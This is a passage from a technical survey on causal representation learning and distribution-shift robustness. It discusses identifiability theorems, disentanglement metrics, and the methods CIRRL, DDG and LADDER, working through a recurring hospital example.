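The theorem is that the reserved coordinates are then an invertible function of z_A, which is block identifiability. The proof starts from the fact that a suitable encoder exists, since the inverse of the true decoder meets both requirements. The second part of the definition prevents the reserved coordinates of any suitable encoder from depending on factors outside A, and sufficiency ensures that they keep all the information about the factors in A.

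Invariance thus produces disentanglement, because requiring part of the representation to stay the same separates the constant factors from those that change. Several invariance properties can apply at once, and if each factor forms its own group, the disentanglement is component-wise. The learner has to know which datasets share each property, and usually how many factors that property covers.

The theorem does not cover factors that belong to no group. For example, an encoder may output z₂ − z₁ in place of z₂. Yao and colleagues state that the remaining factors are also identifiable if they are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder loses no information. These conditions are not sufficient, because an encoder that outputs z₁ and z₂ − z₁ loses no information even when z₁ and z₂ are independent. The learned parts must also be independent of each other.

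The following table condenses their comparison of methods. The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the factors.

| Setting | What stays the same | What the listed results recover |
|---|---|---|
| Several views of one object | The values of the shared factors | Mostly the shared factors as a block |
| Interventions on one factor at a time | The distribution of factors that the intervention does not influence, or part of the score | Mostly single factors, with restrictions on the decoder or causal model |
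| Two different interventions on each factor | Which factor the experimenter changed | Single factors |
| Time series with actions | The distribution of unaffected factors, given the previous time step | The unaffected factors as a block |
| Several prediction tasks | The factors that the tasks share | Single factors |
| IRM, risk extrapolation, group DRO | The risk of the best predictor | No identifiability result |

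The last row groups methods with different conditions, since IRM does not require equal risks. Group DRO does not end with equal risks in the running example, although Yao and colleagues also argue that it does.

### An encoder that passes the tests and still mixes the factors

The second part of the definition of an invariance property is a strong assumption. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, and let the second environment differ only in that it adds 1 to z₂. The distribution of z₁ is the same in both environments. But so is the distribution of

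z₁ + sin(2πz₂),

because adding 1 to z₂ leaves the sine unchanged. An encoder that outputs this sum together with z₂ loses no information, since one can subtract the sine to get z₁ back. It therefore passes the two tests that a learner can carry out, perfect reconstruction and equal distributions, without isolating z₁.

The theorem's sufficiency requirement excludes this encoder, because the reserved coordinate alone must determine z₁, and z₁ + sin(2πz₂) does not. However, a learner without access to z₁ cannot check this requirement. Yao and colleagues equate the second part of their definition with the common assumption that interventions change the slope of the factor's log-density almost everywhere. If z₂ is Gaussian, the shift satisfies that assumption but still allows the sine term.

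Stronger restrictions on the model solve the problem. For instance, if the true and learned decoders are polynomials of the same finite degree, ẑ must be an affine function of z, so no sine can appear. Several of the interventional methods make this polynomial assumption.

### Invariance without a causal intervention

The theorem does not require the invariance to come from a causal mechanism. To test this, Yao and colleagues simulated three factors in which z₁ influences z₂ and z₂ influences z₃. In a second dataset, they drew z₂ from a different distribution but kept z₃ dependent on the old value of z₂. No real intervention does this, because changing z₂ would also change z₃. The distributions of z₁ and z₃ are nevertheless the same in both datasets.

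Yao and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the observations while matching the distribution of two coordinates across the datasets. A flexible regression on these two coordinates explained 86% of the variance in z₁ and 87% in z₃, but only 7% in z₂. Equal distributions were enough to separate the factors in this case. They conclude that a learner needs causal assumptions to find out which factors influence which, but not to find the factors themselves.

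Yao and colleagues' other experiment used videos of groups of three ants, from a study of how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. Biologists had labelled only some of the videos, and a classifier used to label the rest distorts the estimated effect if it makes different errors on treated and untreated ants. Yao and colleagues treated the recordings as environments and added the variance penalty of V-REx. With a weight of 100, the average relative bias in the estimated effect was 20%, compared with 100% for ERM. Raising the weight too far made the results worse. The experiment supports penalising unequal risks for this task, but it did not measure whether the encoder recovered any hidden factor.

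An analyst also has to choose an invariance that suits the problem, and Wang and Veitch showed that this choice depends on the causal structure. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to make the choice from the data. Their method measures how far a representation violates each of Wang and Veitch's three conditions and gives more weight to the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. This works only if the environments differ in ways that distinguish the three causal structures.

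### A robust predictor does not need the factors

IRM and risk extrapolation lack an identifiability result, which reflects a difference between the two goals. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) studies a target Y = f(z) + ε that does not influence the hidden factors z. Its uncertainty set contains every intervention that sets all the factors to fixed values.

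As with observed features, DRO over this set returns the causal predictor, here as a function of the image. The solution is unique even among nonlinear functions, because if another predictor differs from it on any image, the set contains an intervention that produces that image.

But this solution does not determine the representation, because one can apply any invertible function to the factors and undo it in the final predictor without changing the predictions. Requiring the final predictor to be linear helps little. If Y = z₁ + z₂ + ε, a representation that outputs z₁ + z₂ and z₂³ allows the same linear prediction as the true factors. Bing and colleagues point out that this is a problem for recovering the factors but not for making robust predictions.

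The converse also fails, since perfectly recovered factors do not guarantee robust predictions. If the laboratory example began with an image instead of two numbers, recovering X₁ and X₂ component-wise would give the original regression problem, and ERM on the recovered features would still rely on the laboratory reading. Disentanglement makes it possible to drop X₂, but identifying X₂ as the feature to drop requires other information.

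### Restricting how the factors act on the image

Recovered factors are more directly useful when the shift consists of new combinations of familiar values. The relevant results restrict the decoder rather than the distribution of the factors, so the factors can be dependent. In the simplest case Matthes and colleagues consider, no two factors affect the same pixel. If the learned decoder also has this property, and no true factor splits into parts that affect separate pixels, each learned factor is locally an invertible function of one true factor. The result extends to the whole range of factor values if that range is convex and the decoder is suitable.

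Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, let factors affect the same pixels as long as their contributions add up:

x = g₁(z₁) + … + g_d(z_d).

Additivity alone is not enough, because a linear decoder is additive in the true factors and in any linear mixture of them. The decoder also has to be sufficiently nonlinear. To see how this helps, write each true factor as a function zₖ = vₖ(ẑ) of the learned ones. Since the learned decoder is additive, differentiating the image with respect to two different learned factors ẑᵢ and ẑⱼ gives zero. In terms of the true decoder, this means

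Σₖ [gₖ′ · ∂ᵢ∂ⱼvₖ + gₖ″ · ∂ᵢvₖ · ∂ⱼvₖ] = 0.

The derivatives gₖ′ and gₖ″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If all of them are linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero, including ∂ᵢvₖ · ∂ⱼvₖ, so no true factor can depend on two learned factors at the same point. If the training range is connected, the matching between true and learned factors stays the same throughout the range.

### Combinations that never occurred in training

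Additivity also determines images that the learner has never seen. Suppose that the training data contain the combinations (z₁, z₂), (z₁′, z₂) and (z₁, z₂′), but not (z₁′, z₂′). Then

g(z₁′, z₂′) = g(z₁′, z₂) + g(z₁, z₂′) − g(z₁, z₂).

The learned and true decoders agree on the three images on the right, so they also agree on the new one. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, this agreement extends to every combination of values, provided each value occurs somewhere in training. The guarantee excludes scenes in which one object hides another, because the image is then not a sum of separate images of the objects.

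Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider more general decoders of the form

x = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_d(z_d)).

The learner knows the function C, which combines the parts, but has to find the functions φₖ. It also knows the factor values in training, so the result concerns generalisation rather than the discovery of factors. The result requires the training data to contain every value of each factor, in combinations that reveal its full effect. For example, if one object always hid half of another in training, the data would not determine what the hidden half looks like.

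These theorems concern decoders, which produce images from factors. Prediction goes from images to factors, and an encoder trained only on familiar combinations of factors may fail on new ones even if the decoder is correct. One can address this by using the decoder to generate images of the new combinations and training the encoder on them.

Even if the factors are identified, the training data may not determine how to predict the target Y for unseen combinations of them. If Y = q₁(z₁) + q₂(z₂) + noise, the additive formula also determines the best prediction for those combinations. But if z₁ and z₂ can interact in an arbitrary way, as two drugs might, nothing in the training data determines their joint effect in an unseen combination.

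### Disentangled inputs that did not generalise

These results need a restricted decoder. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) show experimentally what can happen without one. They trained convolutional networks to draw a blurred dot at a given position (x, y), with separate input units for x and y, so the inputs were perfectly disentangled from the start. The training data covered every value of x and every value of y, but left out all positions in a central square.

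The networks failed in most of the square with every coordinate encoding Liang and colleagues tried. They drew several dots instead of one. These dots shared one coordinate with the requested point and resembled dots from training. Measurements inside the networks showed that the effects of x and y became less separate from layer to layer.

The theory of additive decoders helps explain the result. A blurred dot is the product of a horizontal and a vertical profile, not a sum. Applying the additive formula to it gives dots at (x′, y) and (x, y′), minus one at (x, y), which resembles what the networks drew. A decoder built to multiply two profiles would fit the framework of Wiedemer and colleagues, but an ordinary convolutional network has no such constraint.

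Liang and colleagues found two remedies, both of which make the network represent each coordinate as a pattern in the image. One gives every value of x and of y its own image-sized matrix and penalises complicated matrices. Without the penalty, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on new ones.

The other remedy adds training images of vertical and horizontal stripes, each of which shows only one coordinate. A network trained only on stripes drew crossed stripes at new positions, but adding a modest number of dot images to the training data made it draw proper dots instead. For images N pixels wide, the data needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to N with stripes and dots, but to N³ with dots alone.

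The task is a toy problem, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that their remedies work everywhere. But evidence from richer models is consistent with their findings. They cite Montero and colleagues, who found that how well a model handled new combinations had little to do with how disentangled its representation was.

### Measuring whether the factors were recovered

Such comparisons depend on a reliable measure of disentanglement. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual measures on artificial encoders with exactly known properties. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one learned coordinate and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs. It is meant to detect component-wise recovery, but it can be high even when the encoder has not achieved this.

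Correlated factors are one cause. Suppose an encoder outputs 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, where the factors have equal variance and correlation ρ. The MCC is then

(2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ).

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is ρ = 0.9, although the encoder mixes them in the same way in both cases. Correlated factors are common in the settings where researchers worry about spurious features, so the MCC is least reliable there.

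Joshi and colleagues also found that an encoder that kept one factor and dropped all the others still had an MCC of 1, because the measure scores only matched pairs. In one setting with half as many learned coordinates as test examples, pure noise scored 0.83 because the measure uses the best matches among many chance correlations. They consider the MCC unreliable once the number of coordinates exceeds about a tenth of the number of examples. An evaluation with 64 coordinates and 500 labelled images exceeds that limit.

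A common alternative is R², the share of each factor's variance that a regression on the learned coordinates explains. In the same tests, R² remained reliable with correlated factors and random encoders. But a linear regression can undo any linear mixture, so a high R² does not distinguish affine from component-wise recovery. DCI disentanglement measures whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. Its scores were low for mildly mixed representations and inflated for mixed ones with many surplus coordinates. None of the measures passed every test.

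All these measures require the true factors, which are unavailable for most real data. Researchers can instead check whether repeated training runs give the same representation. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls such agreement "statistical identifiability" and reserves "structural identifiability" for agreement with the true factors.

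If a network's outputs are the same in every run, and the layers after some representation change distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, then the representations from different runs provably differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Independent component analysis, which rotates the coordinates to make them as independent as possible, can then remove most of this ambiguity if the coordinates are not Gaussian.

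Recovering the true factors requires a similar assumption about the real process behind the data, and repeated runs cannot confirm that assumption. Nelson and colleagues also applied the procedure to a large model of cell microscopy images, where it separated biological variation from technical differences between batches and substantially improved generalisation.

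## Three methods that build a guarantee on disentangled representations

After the hidden factors are recovered, it remains to determine how much a predictor should rely on each of them. CIRRL (causality-inspired robustness via representation learning), the method of Sola and colleagues, does this by applying DRIG to the output of a learned encoder. It combines all three families: an encoder that recovers the factors up to an affine map, a penalty on differences in risk between environments, and a theorem about worst-case risk.

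### The model behind CIRRL

The input X, which may be an image or a list of gene activities, has d dimensions. An unknown function φ\* maps it to k ≤ d hidden factors Z = φ\*(X). The factors and the target obey a linear structural causal model,

(Z, Y) = B(Z, Y) + ε + δₑ,

where B is a matrix of coefficients, ε is noise with mean zero, and δₑ is the shift intervention in environment e, independent of ε. The reference environment has no shift. In the test environment an unknown shift v replaces δₑ, while B, φ\* and the distribution of ε stay the same.

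All the nonlinearity is in φ\*. The entries of ε may be correlated, which allows for hidden common causes. The target may also cause some of the factors, as illness severity causes the laboratory reading. The learner never estimates B, and Sola and colleagues point out that assuming such a model exists is much weaker than assuming the data identify it.

### Two training steps

The first step uses no target values. An encoder turns each input into k numbers, and a decoder that also receives random noise turns these numbers back into an input. If X̂ and X̂′ are two random reconstructions from the same code, the loss is

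E‖X − X̂‖ − ½E‖X̂ − X̂′‖.

The first term pulls the reconstructions towards the original input. The second rewards variety among the reconstructions, so that the decoder reproduces the whole distribution of inputs that share a code, not just a typical one. A third network assigns each environment a Gaussian distribution, and a second loss of the same form pushes the encoder's output in that environment towards that distribution.

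The Gaussian shape matters for identifiability. Kivva and colleagues proved that if the factors follow a mixture of Gaussians and the true decoder is piecewise affine and close to one-to-one, the distribution of the inputs determines the factors up to an affine map. The result for polynomial decoders leads to the same conclusion.

In the second step, CIRRL subtracts the reference environment's means from the learned factors and the target, then minimises the DRIG objective over linear predictors. Let Mₑ be the matrix of mean products of the learned factors in environment e, and mₑ the vector of their mean products with the target. The solution is

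b = [M₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ(Mₑ − M₀)]⁻¹ [m₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ(mₑ − m₀)].

(The paper's formula multiplies each environment's factors by the reference environment's targets. This is presumably a misprint, since the objective uses each environment's own targets.) Trying a new γ only requires solving this equation again with the same encoder.

The uncertainty set contains every shift v with

E[vvᵀ] ≼ γ Σₑ ωₑ E[δₑδₑᵀ].

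The objective equals the worst-case risk over this set, by the linear DRIG theorem applied to Z. The theorem's condition on the reference environment holds automatically because that environment has no shift.

### Why an affine map is enough

The encoder returns AZ + c for some unknown invertible matrix A and vector c, and centring removes c. A linear predictor with coefficients b on AZ computes the same function of the input as one with coefficients Aᵀb on Z. Since A is invertible, every linear predictor on Z corresponds to exactly one b. The set of functions available to the learner is therefore the same for every A.

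The risk of a function depends only on its predictions, and the true equations define the uncertainty set, so neither depends on A. The DRIG objective therefore has the same minimum for every A, at the same function of the input and with the same worst-case risk.

For an illustration, suppose the hospitals in the running example supply scans, from which the encoder extracts X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂. Both numbers contain the laboratory reading, so dropping one of them would not remove it. With training hospitals at s = 0 and s = 2 and γ = 4, DRIG returns

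0.5(X₁ + X₂) + 0.4(X₁ − X₂) = 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂,

the same predictor as before.

This works because DRIG treats all invertible linear recodings alike, unlike many common procedures. For instance, the sum of squared coefficients, a common penalty, is 0.41 for this predictor in the mixed coordinates and 0.82 in the original ones. Selecting a subset of the coordinates would also give different results in the two systems.

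Component-wise recovery is not enough for CIRRL. For example, an encoder that outputs X₁ and X₂³ separates the factors perfectly, but no linear function of its output equals 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂. A nonlinear final predictor could undo the cube, but the DRIG theorem covers only linear predictors.

In principle, a weaker condition than affine recovery would be enough. If γ = 4 were fixed in advance, the encoder could output only 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂. But finding this combination requires target values, and a different γ would require a different encoder.

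### Whether a nonlinear predictor could do better

Sola and colleagues also prove that no function of the input, even one that is nonlinear in the factors, has a lower worst-case risk than CIRRL's predictor. They assume that ε and v have elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian, and that the average shift adds no constant to the best prediction of the target from the factors. Under these assumptions, the best prediction for any single shift is linear in Z.

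The proof then moves from the best predictor for each shift to the best predictor for the worst case. This step is not valid in general, but it is valid here because the same shift, one whose mean squares and products equal the upper limit of the set, is the worst for every linear predictor. If ε is Gaussian, one can take this shift to be Gaussian with mean zero. The best predictor under it is then linear, so no function does better there than CIRRL's predictor, which does no worse on any other shift in the set than on this one.

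This version of the argument does not require the other shifts to be elliptical. In the Gaussian running example, no function of the scan can guarantee a risk below 0.90 over all offsets up to s = 8.

### An encoder that is only approximately right

The theorem assumes an exact affine map, and Sola and colleagues give no version for an encoder with errors. To see what can go wrong, suppose that the encoder returns X₂ correctly but distorts the other factor to

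X₁ + 0.05(X₂² − 3).

With a Gaussian offset, the predictor that gives these outputs weights 0.9 and 0.1 has risk 0.86 at s = 0 and 0.95 at s = 2. For γ = 4, the DRIG objective extrapolates from these two values to a worst-case risk of 1.23, but the actual risk at s = 8 is 1.52.

The extrapolation fails because the excess risk no longer grows in proportion to s. Squaring X₂ makes the distortion grow faster, but the distortion is still small at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

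If the encoder's errors change the predictions by at most η in root mean square under every shift in the set, the square root of the worst-case risk rises by at most η. But η depends on the encoder's errors on test inputs. A large γ is meant for factors well outside their training range, where the training data do least to limit those errors.

The theorem assumes that the number of factors k is known, so a wrong value of k is a further source of error. Practitioners choose k by training encoders with several values and looking for the point where the loss stops falling.

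### Simulated factors and single-cell data

For their simulation, Sola and colleagues generated two factors and used a polynomial to turn them into 10 observed variables. The training data came from one reference environment and four shifted ones, with 2,000 examples each. The loss fell sharply from one factor to two and then levelled off, which matches the number of factors they generated.

In the simulation, the mean squares and products of the test shift equal η times their averages over the training shifts. This puts the test environment at the edge of the uncertainty set for γ = η, so the simulation tests the theorem directly, under conditions that favour the method. CIRRL had lower test error than neural networks trained with ERM and IRM. IRM did worse than ERM, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the shifts. Raising γ too far increased CIRRL's error.

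CIRRL kept its advantage when the test data came from a skewed distribution instead, and the CIRRL paper concludes that the elliptical assumption could probably be relaxed. The theory predicts most of this, because the shape of a shift does not affect the squared error of a fixed linear predictor on the true factors.

The second experiment reused the single-cell data and prediction task from the DRIG experiments. No number of factors was clearly best, but the researchers recommend three or four. CIRRL generally predicted better than the ERM and IRM networks in environments where unobserved genes were perturbed, especially for larger γ, and its error levelled off for γ above 10. The published comparison omits linear DRIG and anchor regression, so it does not show whether the learned representation improved on DRIG applied directly to the gene activities.

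### Constraining the variation factor

An earlier method uses disentanglement to make a predictor ignore a factor altogether. *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) splits each image into a semantic factor, which determines the label, and a variation factor, such as colour or background. Its method, disentanglement-constrained domain generalisation (DDG), has an encoder for each factor and a decoder D that combines the two codes into an image.

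They assume that the label's conditional distribution stays the same if one replaces the variation factor of an image x with that of another image x̃. The ideal objective would be the worst-case risk over all environments. DDG instead minimises the ordinary training risk subject to

distance between x and D(semantic code of x, variation code of x̃) ≤ τ

for almost all pairs of images. The constraint thus applies to images, and the invariance of the predictions is an assumption.

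The tolerance τ can be too small or too large. With τ = 0, the decoder has to return x whatever x̃ is, so it must ignore the variation code, and the semantic code must contain everything about the image, which is the opposite of disentanglement. If the variation factor is the brightness of a dot, τ must be at least as large as the change in the image when the brightness changes. But a tolerance that large may also permit small changes that matter for the label, such as the few strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

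To solve the problem, Zhang and colleagues turn to its dual,

maximum over λ ≥ 0 of the minimum over the networks of: training risk + λ(average distance − τ).

Training alternates between updating the networks and updating λ, which rises while the average distance exceeds τ and falls otherwise. The method requires no environment labels. One can also add the recombined images to the training data, each with the label of the image that supplied its semantic code.

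The main theorem bounds the gap between the optimal value of the original problem and that of the dual with n training examples. Up to constants in the last term, the gap is at most

(1 + λ) · max(L₁ε₁, L₂ε₂) + √(log n / n).

Here ε₁ is the error with which the network can approximate the ideal semantic encoder, and ε₂ is the corresponding error in the recombined images. L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the loss and the image distance can change. The multiplier λ measures how much the training risk would fall if the constraint were looser, so approximation errors matter more when the constraint is hard to satisfy. The last term is sampling error.

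The proof relies on the original problem and its dual having the same optimal value. A strictly feasible solution ensures this for convex problems, but a nonlinear decoder generally makes the constraint non-convex. The dual also limits the average distance, whereas the original constraint limits the distance for almost every pair.

More importantly for out-of-distribution generalisation, every term in the bound concerns the training problem. A separate bound in the paper covers the test error, but it closely resembles that of Albuquerque and colleagues and, like theirs, contains terms that the training data cannot determine. DDG therefore has a guarantee for its optimisation, but its robustness to a new variation factor depends on the assumption about predictions.

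DDG did well in experiments with image classification. The table gives average accuracy over the held-out environments, in per cent:

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | DDG | DDG with recombined images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation of digits | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 87.2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| VLCS | Source collection of the photos | 77.8 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
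| Camelyon17 | Medical centre | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |

The largest gain within PACS was on sketches, from 80.4% to 84.8%. On VLCS, a version of DANN that matches features separately for each label reached 80.2%, slightly above DDG without recombined images. Zhang and colleagues selected the models for every method with validation data from the test environment, so the comparison is reasonable, but someone without such data could not expect these accuracies.

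### Using the style factor to choose a prediction rule

If the prediction rule changes between environments and the variation factor shows how, discarding that factor wastes information. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case. LADDER separates causal features from style features, then predicts the label from the causal features and uses the style features only to compare environments.

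The encoders learn this division from several losses at once. These require the causal features to predict the label but not the environment, the style features to predict the environment, and the two sets of features to be uncorrelated. LADDER then freezes the encoders, fits a separate classifier on the causal features in each training environment, and stores that environment's distribution of style features.

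For a new environment, LADDER computes the style distribution from unlabelled inputs and finds the K training environments with the closest distributions. It averages their classifiers' scores, with weights that decrease exponentially with distance. LADDER is close to domain adaptation because it needs unlabelled inputs from the new environment to compute the weights, although it never retrains the networks.

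The method relies on a smoothness assumption. If νₑ is the style distribution in environment e, then for any two environments,

difference between their prediction rules ≤ L · (Wasserstein distance between νₑ and νₑ′).

In particular, environments with the same style distribution must have the same rule, which is a demanding assumption. Suppose the classifiers in the running example use both features, and the distribution of X₂ serves as the style distribution. If one laboratory reports severity on a reversed scale, so that X₂ = −Y + n, its readings have the same distribution as those of an ordinary laboratory without an offset, but the best predictor is (X₁ − X₂)/2 instead of (X₁ + X₂)/2, so no value of L satisfies the assumption. Comparing the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ would solve this, because the reversed scale makes their correlation negative.

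One can check the assumption among the training environments, because they have labels, but not for the new environment. Jiang and colleagues found that classifiers for satellite images transferred less well between environments whose styles were further apart, as the assumption implies.

### The terms of LADDER's error bound

The theorem bounds the expected error in the coefficients of the combined classifier, assuming the true rule in each environment is a linear classifier on the causal features. Let there be m training environments with at least n examples each, n₀ unlabelled inputs from the new one, p classifier coefficients, and r > 2 style features. Up to constants, the bound is

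√((p + log m)/n) + n₀^(−1/r) + ((1 + log m)/n)^(1/r) + (K/m)^(1/q),

where q is the dimension of the space in which the style distributions vary.

The proof splits the error into parts with the triangle inequality. The first term is the gap between each selected classifier and its own environment's true rule, which arises because training data are limited. That true rule differs from the new environment's rule by at most L times the distance between the two environments' style distributions. The second and third terms come from the error in estimating those distributions. The last term is the typical distance to the K-th nearest training environment, so it depends on how densely the training environments cover the possible styles.

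The two estimation terms shrink slowly if there are many style features. With r = 10, halving the second term takes 1,024 times as many unlabelled inputs. With q = 3 and fixed K, halving the last term takes eight times as many environments, however many examples each one has. The theorem also assumes that the training environments are random draws from a population and that the new one lies in a well-represented part of it. Because the weights are non-negative, LADDER can only interpolate between the rules it has learned.

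LADDER's theory, unlike CIRRL's, covers an imperfect encoder. For a fixed number of environments, the bound gains a term proportional to the encoder's root mean squared error. But the theorem assumes that this error has the same limit in the new environment as in the training environments, a condition that failed in the example with X₂².

A further theorem shows that, in a linear model, a style encoder that keeps its outputs uncorrelated in every environment recovers the style factors up to order and scale, provided that the factors' variances change between environments in different proportions. The outputs may still contain some causal content, but Jiang and colleagues rule this out under additional conditions, including that the style features have the same mean for every label within an environment. The uncertainty about order and scale is harmless because rescaling changes the distances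 only by a bounded factor.

### How LADDER performed

The first dataset, FMoW, has satellite images from different years and 62 types of land use. In iWildCam, automatic cameras photograph wildlife of 182 species, and the new environments are camera locations absent from training. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in per cent:

| Method | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 42.3 |
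| IRM | 46.7 | 34.6 |
| ARM-CML, which also uses a summary of the new inputs | 47.9 | 54.1 |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7 | 44.4 |
| LADDER with only the nearest environment | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 61.7 |

On FMoW, LADDER beat ERM by 3.5 points, of which equal weights account for 3.0. Most of the gain therefore came from the encoders and the separate classifiers rather than the comparison of styles. Accuracy in the worst region was 31.5%, against 30.7% for ERM, a difference well within the variation between runs.

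On iWildCam, the style weights added 17 points over equal weights. LADDER and ARM-CML used information about which images came from the same camera, but ERM and IRM did not. The gain also depends on the measure. On macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones, LADDER scored 11.6, ERM 11.2 and ARM-CML 14.7. This may be because the weights favour cameras with a similar mix of common species, which helps little with the rare ones.

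### What each method needs from its representation

The required level of identifiability depends on how a method uses the factors:

| Method | What the representation must recover | Which test distributions are covered |
|---|---|---|
| CIRRL | All factors, up to one affine map | All shift interventions within the limit set by γ, with unchanged coefficients |
| DDG | The semantic factor, separate from the variation factor | Any change in the variation factor, by assumption and not by the duality theorem |
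| LADDER | Causal features up to a linear map, and style features up to a map that roughly preserves distances | Environments with styles close to those in training, if similar styles imply similar rules |

DDG must separate a factor from the others to ignore it, so it needs block identifiability. It would fail if an affine map mixed the two factors, though such a map is harmless for CIRRL. LADDER needs a similar separation between causal and style features, but it still works if the features within each group are linearly recoded, because averaging linear classifiers gives the same result in any linear coordinates.

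The three guarantees differ in whether they cover the hospital with the reversed scale. CIRRL's guarantee does not apply there because a coefficient has changed, and the predictor 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂ has risk 1.26. A predictor that ignores the laboratory reading, as DDG intends, keeps its risk of 1. LADDER, which compares joint distributions, can reach a risk of 0.5 if the training data include hospitals with the same reversed scale. If the data include only ordinary hospitals without offsets, LADDER uses (X₁ + X₂)/2 and has risk 3.5.

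## Unidentified directions and computational hardness: two limits on invariance methods

DRIG and CIRRL protect against larger versions of the shifts that separate the training environments. But a new hospital may also differ in ways that the training hospitals did not. In the running example, the laboratory offset varies between training hospitals, while the equation for X₁ is the same in all of them.

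### Two models that fit the same data

So far X₁ has been a cause of the illness, but the training data also fit other explanations. Let H be a hidden risk factor with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X₁ = H + u,

Y = H + cu + e,

X₂ = Y + n + d.

Here u is an independent shift in X₁ that is zero in every training hospital, and c is the effect on Y of raising X₁ by one unit. When u is zero, X₁ equals H, so Y = X₁ + e for every value of c. The training data are therefore the same whatever c is, no matter how many hospitals with different laboratory offsets contribute.

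X₁ is a cause of the illness when c = 1, as before, but only reflects the hidden risk factor when c = 0. A negative c could describe a drug that doctors give in higher doses to patients at higher risk.

Now suppose that u has mean square t = 4 in a new hospital. The predictor X₁ has error e + (c − 1)u there, so its risk is 1 + (c − 1)²t. This is 1 if c = 1, 5 if c = 0 and 17 if c = −1. The worst-case risk over such shifts therefore depends on c, which the training data do not determine.

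### The worst case over all models that fit

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out what a learner can still guarantee in this situation. In their linear model,

X = A + η and Y = β · X + ξ.

The shift A differs between environments and is independent of the noise terms η and ξ, which may be correlated with each other. β and the noise distribution are the same everywhere, and one reference environment has no shift. For any other environment,

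E[XY] − (E[XY] in the reference environment) = E[AAᵀ]β.

This equation determines β only along the directions in which the training environments shifted the features. If a vector α is perpendicular to all those directions, β + α fits the data equally well after a suitable change in the noise covariances. Kostin and colleagues call such models observationally equivalent.

The guarantees of anchor regression and DRIG hold despite this ambiguity if test shifts stay within the training directions, because all equivalent models then imply the same worst-case risk. For other shifts, Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk, which is the highest worst-case risk across all models that fit the data. This risk is infinite for every predictor unless β is bounded, so they assume that its length is at most C.

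Let the test shifts be as large as γ times the training shifts, described by a matrix M, and have mean square up to γ′ in each of some new directions. Write β_S for the part of β that the data determine, b_R for the part of the predictor's coefficients b that lies in the new directions, and K = √(C² − |β_S|²) for the greatest possible length of the undetermined part of β. The worst-case robust risk is then

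γ′(K + |b_R|)² + γ(b − β_S)ᵀM(b − β_S) + (risk in the reference environment).

The last two terms are the usual objective of anchor regression or DRIG. The first term arises because a shift v in the new directions changes the error by (α − b_R) · v, where α is the undetermined part of β. The least favourable α has length K and points in the opposite direction to b_R, so the length of α − b_R is K plus the length of b_R.

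No predictor can bring the first term below γ′K², so the best achievable value grows in proportion to γ′. Above a certain γ′, the best predictor has b_R = 0, so it does not use the new directions. Least squares, anchor regression and DRIG do not use γ′ to choose b. Their risk grows at the faster rate (K + |b_R|)², and they move further from the optimum as γ′ increases. For very small γ′, anchor regression and DRIG are close to optimal.

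In the running example, the data show that X₂ has no effect on Y but leave c undetermined. With C = 1 and laboratory offsets up to s = 8, the worst-case robust risk is

t(1 + |a|)² + (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + 9b².

Here t and 8 limit the total shift in each feature, including any part that reaches X₂ through Y. The table compares predictors trained on hospitals with s = 0 and s = 2.

| Predictor | a | b | t = 0 | t = 0.25 | t = 1 | t = 4 |
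|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.44 | 2.14 | 4.22 | 12.56 |
| DRIG (γ = 4) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 4.51 | 15.34 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 17.00 |
| Best for each t | varies | varies | 0.90 | 1.61 | 2.64 | 5.64 |

DRIG does worse than ERM once t exceeds about 0.65. It protects against the laboratory offset by moving weight from X₂ to X₁, which increases the damage from a shift in X₁. The best predictor gives X₁ zero weight once t exceeds 0.82.

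If c is in fact 1, that caution increases the risk at a hospital without any shift. The predictor that ignores X₁ has risk 1.37 there, compared with 1 for the predictor that uses X₁ alone. The increase also depends on C, which the analyst has to choose from background knowledge.

More varied data would help more than a better method. In a hospital where u has mean square 1, the mean of X₁Y would rise by exactly c, which would settle the question. Kostin and colleagues suggest using their framework to choose the next intervention.

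### Gene data with unseen perturbations

Kostin and colleagues tested their estimator on single-cell data from the same source as the DRIG experiments, but for a different cell line, K562. The processed data cover 162,751 cells and 622 genes. They used each of 28 genes in turn as the target, with the three genes most strongly correlated with it as features.

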